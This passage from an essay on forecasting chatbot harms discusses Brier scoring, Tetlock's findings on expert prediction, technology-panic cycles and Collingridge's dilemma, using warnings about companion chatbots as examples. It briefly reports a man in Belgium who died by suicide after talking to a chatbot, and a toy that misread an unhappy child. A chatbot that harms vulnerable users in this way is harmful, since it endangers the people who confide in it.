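With the earlier date, the critic scores worse than someone who knows nothing, and the sceptic scores very well. With the later date, their positions reverse, though the critic's understanding of machines is the same in both columns. If a warning has no date, its author can claim the better score whenever the harm arrives and say "not yet" until then.

A forecaster has to define the outcome as carefully as the date. A judge could reasonably deny that "wide harm" has happened even now, because trials find little average effect on loneliness and nobody knows how often chatbots cause severe harm. The critic would then still score 0.36 in 2026. A better question would name a source and a threshold, such as whether a health agency will report that chatbots contributed to at least 100 deaths in one country in a single year.

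Brier's rule also discourages exaggeration. A critic who believes the chance is 60% can expect an average score of 0.24 by saying so. If the same critic claims to be certain, the expected score worsens to 0.40, because the forecast scores 1 in the 40% of cases where nothing happens. Public debate encourages exaggeration, because a confident warning usually gets more attention than a 60% one.

The score from one forecast is very weak evidence of skill, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. Telling skill from luck takes dozens of forecasts, and no critic of conversational machines has left a record of nearly that many.

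### Should people try to forecast these harms at all?

To test whether experts can predict public events, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). As a group, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. The famous ones were, if anything, less accurate than the others. People who explained everything with one big idea did worse than people who drew on many. This suggests that several critics of conversational machines, and some of their opponents, may have been poor forecasters, because they too relied on one big idea.

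Tetlock concluded that forecasters should use numbers and keep score. Most warnings about chatbots are no clearer than a 1951 American intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, recounts that Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the report, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had all agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

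His approach has limits, though. The best forecasters in his later tournaments mostly answered questions about the next year or so, while Weizenbaum was writing about decades. Tetlock and his colleagues later studied predictions up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Long-range forecasting may be possible for some subjects and hopeless for others, and nobody has tested which is true of emotionally persuasive machines.

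Scoring also works badly for rare disasters. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The difference is negligible, yet a government might reasonably spend ten times as much on the larger risk. A warning can be worth acting on even if the disaster probably won't happen, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down.

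*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the University of Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben, examines why societies keep having the same argument about new technologies. It begins with a 1941 study that described more than half of the children examined as severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In Orben's account, a new technology alarms the public, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing because they have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology. By the time they have good evidence, the public is worrying about something newer.

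Orben's cycle explains why good evidence comes too late, whether or not the fear is justified. Orben doesn't argue that the latest fear is groundless, although opponents of regulation often cite this kind of history to suggest it is. Something like the cycle is already happening with chatbots, as OpenAI has removed GPT-4o, the model that Fang and colleagues tested, from ChatGPT. Old panics are also a weak guide to chatbots because, unlike a radio drama, a chatbot can reply to a child who mentions suicide.

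In *If and Then* (2007), an essay about nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised arguments that begin by supposing a technology might exist, then treat it as if it were on its way and demand an urgent response to its consequences. He argued that moral attention is scarce, so concern about imaginary machines takes it away from real ones.

The table partly supports him. The warnings about machines that could replace nurses or bring up children have not come true, while those based on how people behaved with existing machines were more accurate on the whole. But eight warnings, chosen because they are well known, are too few to establish a rule. Even the Sharkeys' work on an extreme case was partly useful, because it also explained why a machine would misread an unhappy child, as a talking toy has since done.

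Nordmann's advice is also hard to follow without waiting for somebody to get hurt. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) spent that spring interviewing researchers and executives who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Several already feared that people would form unhealthy attachments to chatbots, and one mentioned a man in Belgium who had killed himself after talking to a chatbot named Eliza on the app Chai. Another, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola, said that consequences are "very hard to anticipate", and that many people think "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". New York's law on companion chatbots took effect two and a half years later, after more deaths.

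David Collingridge had described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought that predictions would often be wrong, so people should prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and cheap to correct, rather than try harder to predict.

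Users' attachment to a chatbot makes it harder to correct, even though a company can change the software for all of them in an afternoon. OpenAI, for example, brought back GPT-4o because users complained.
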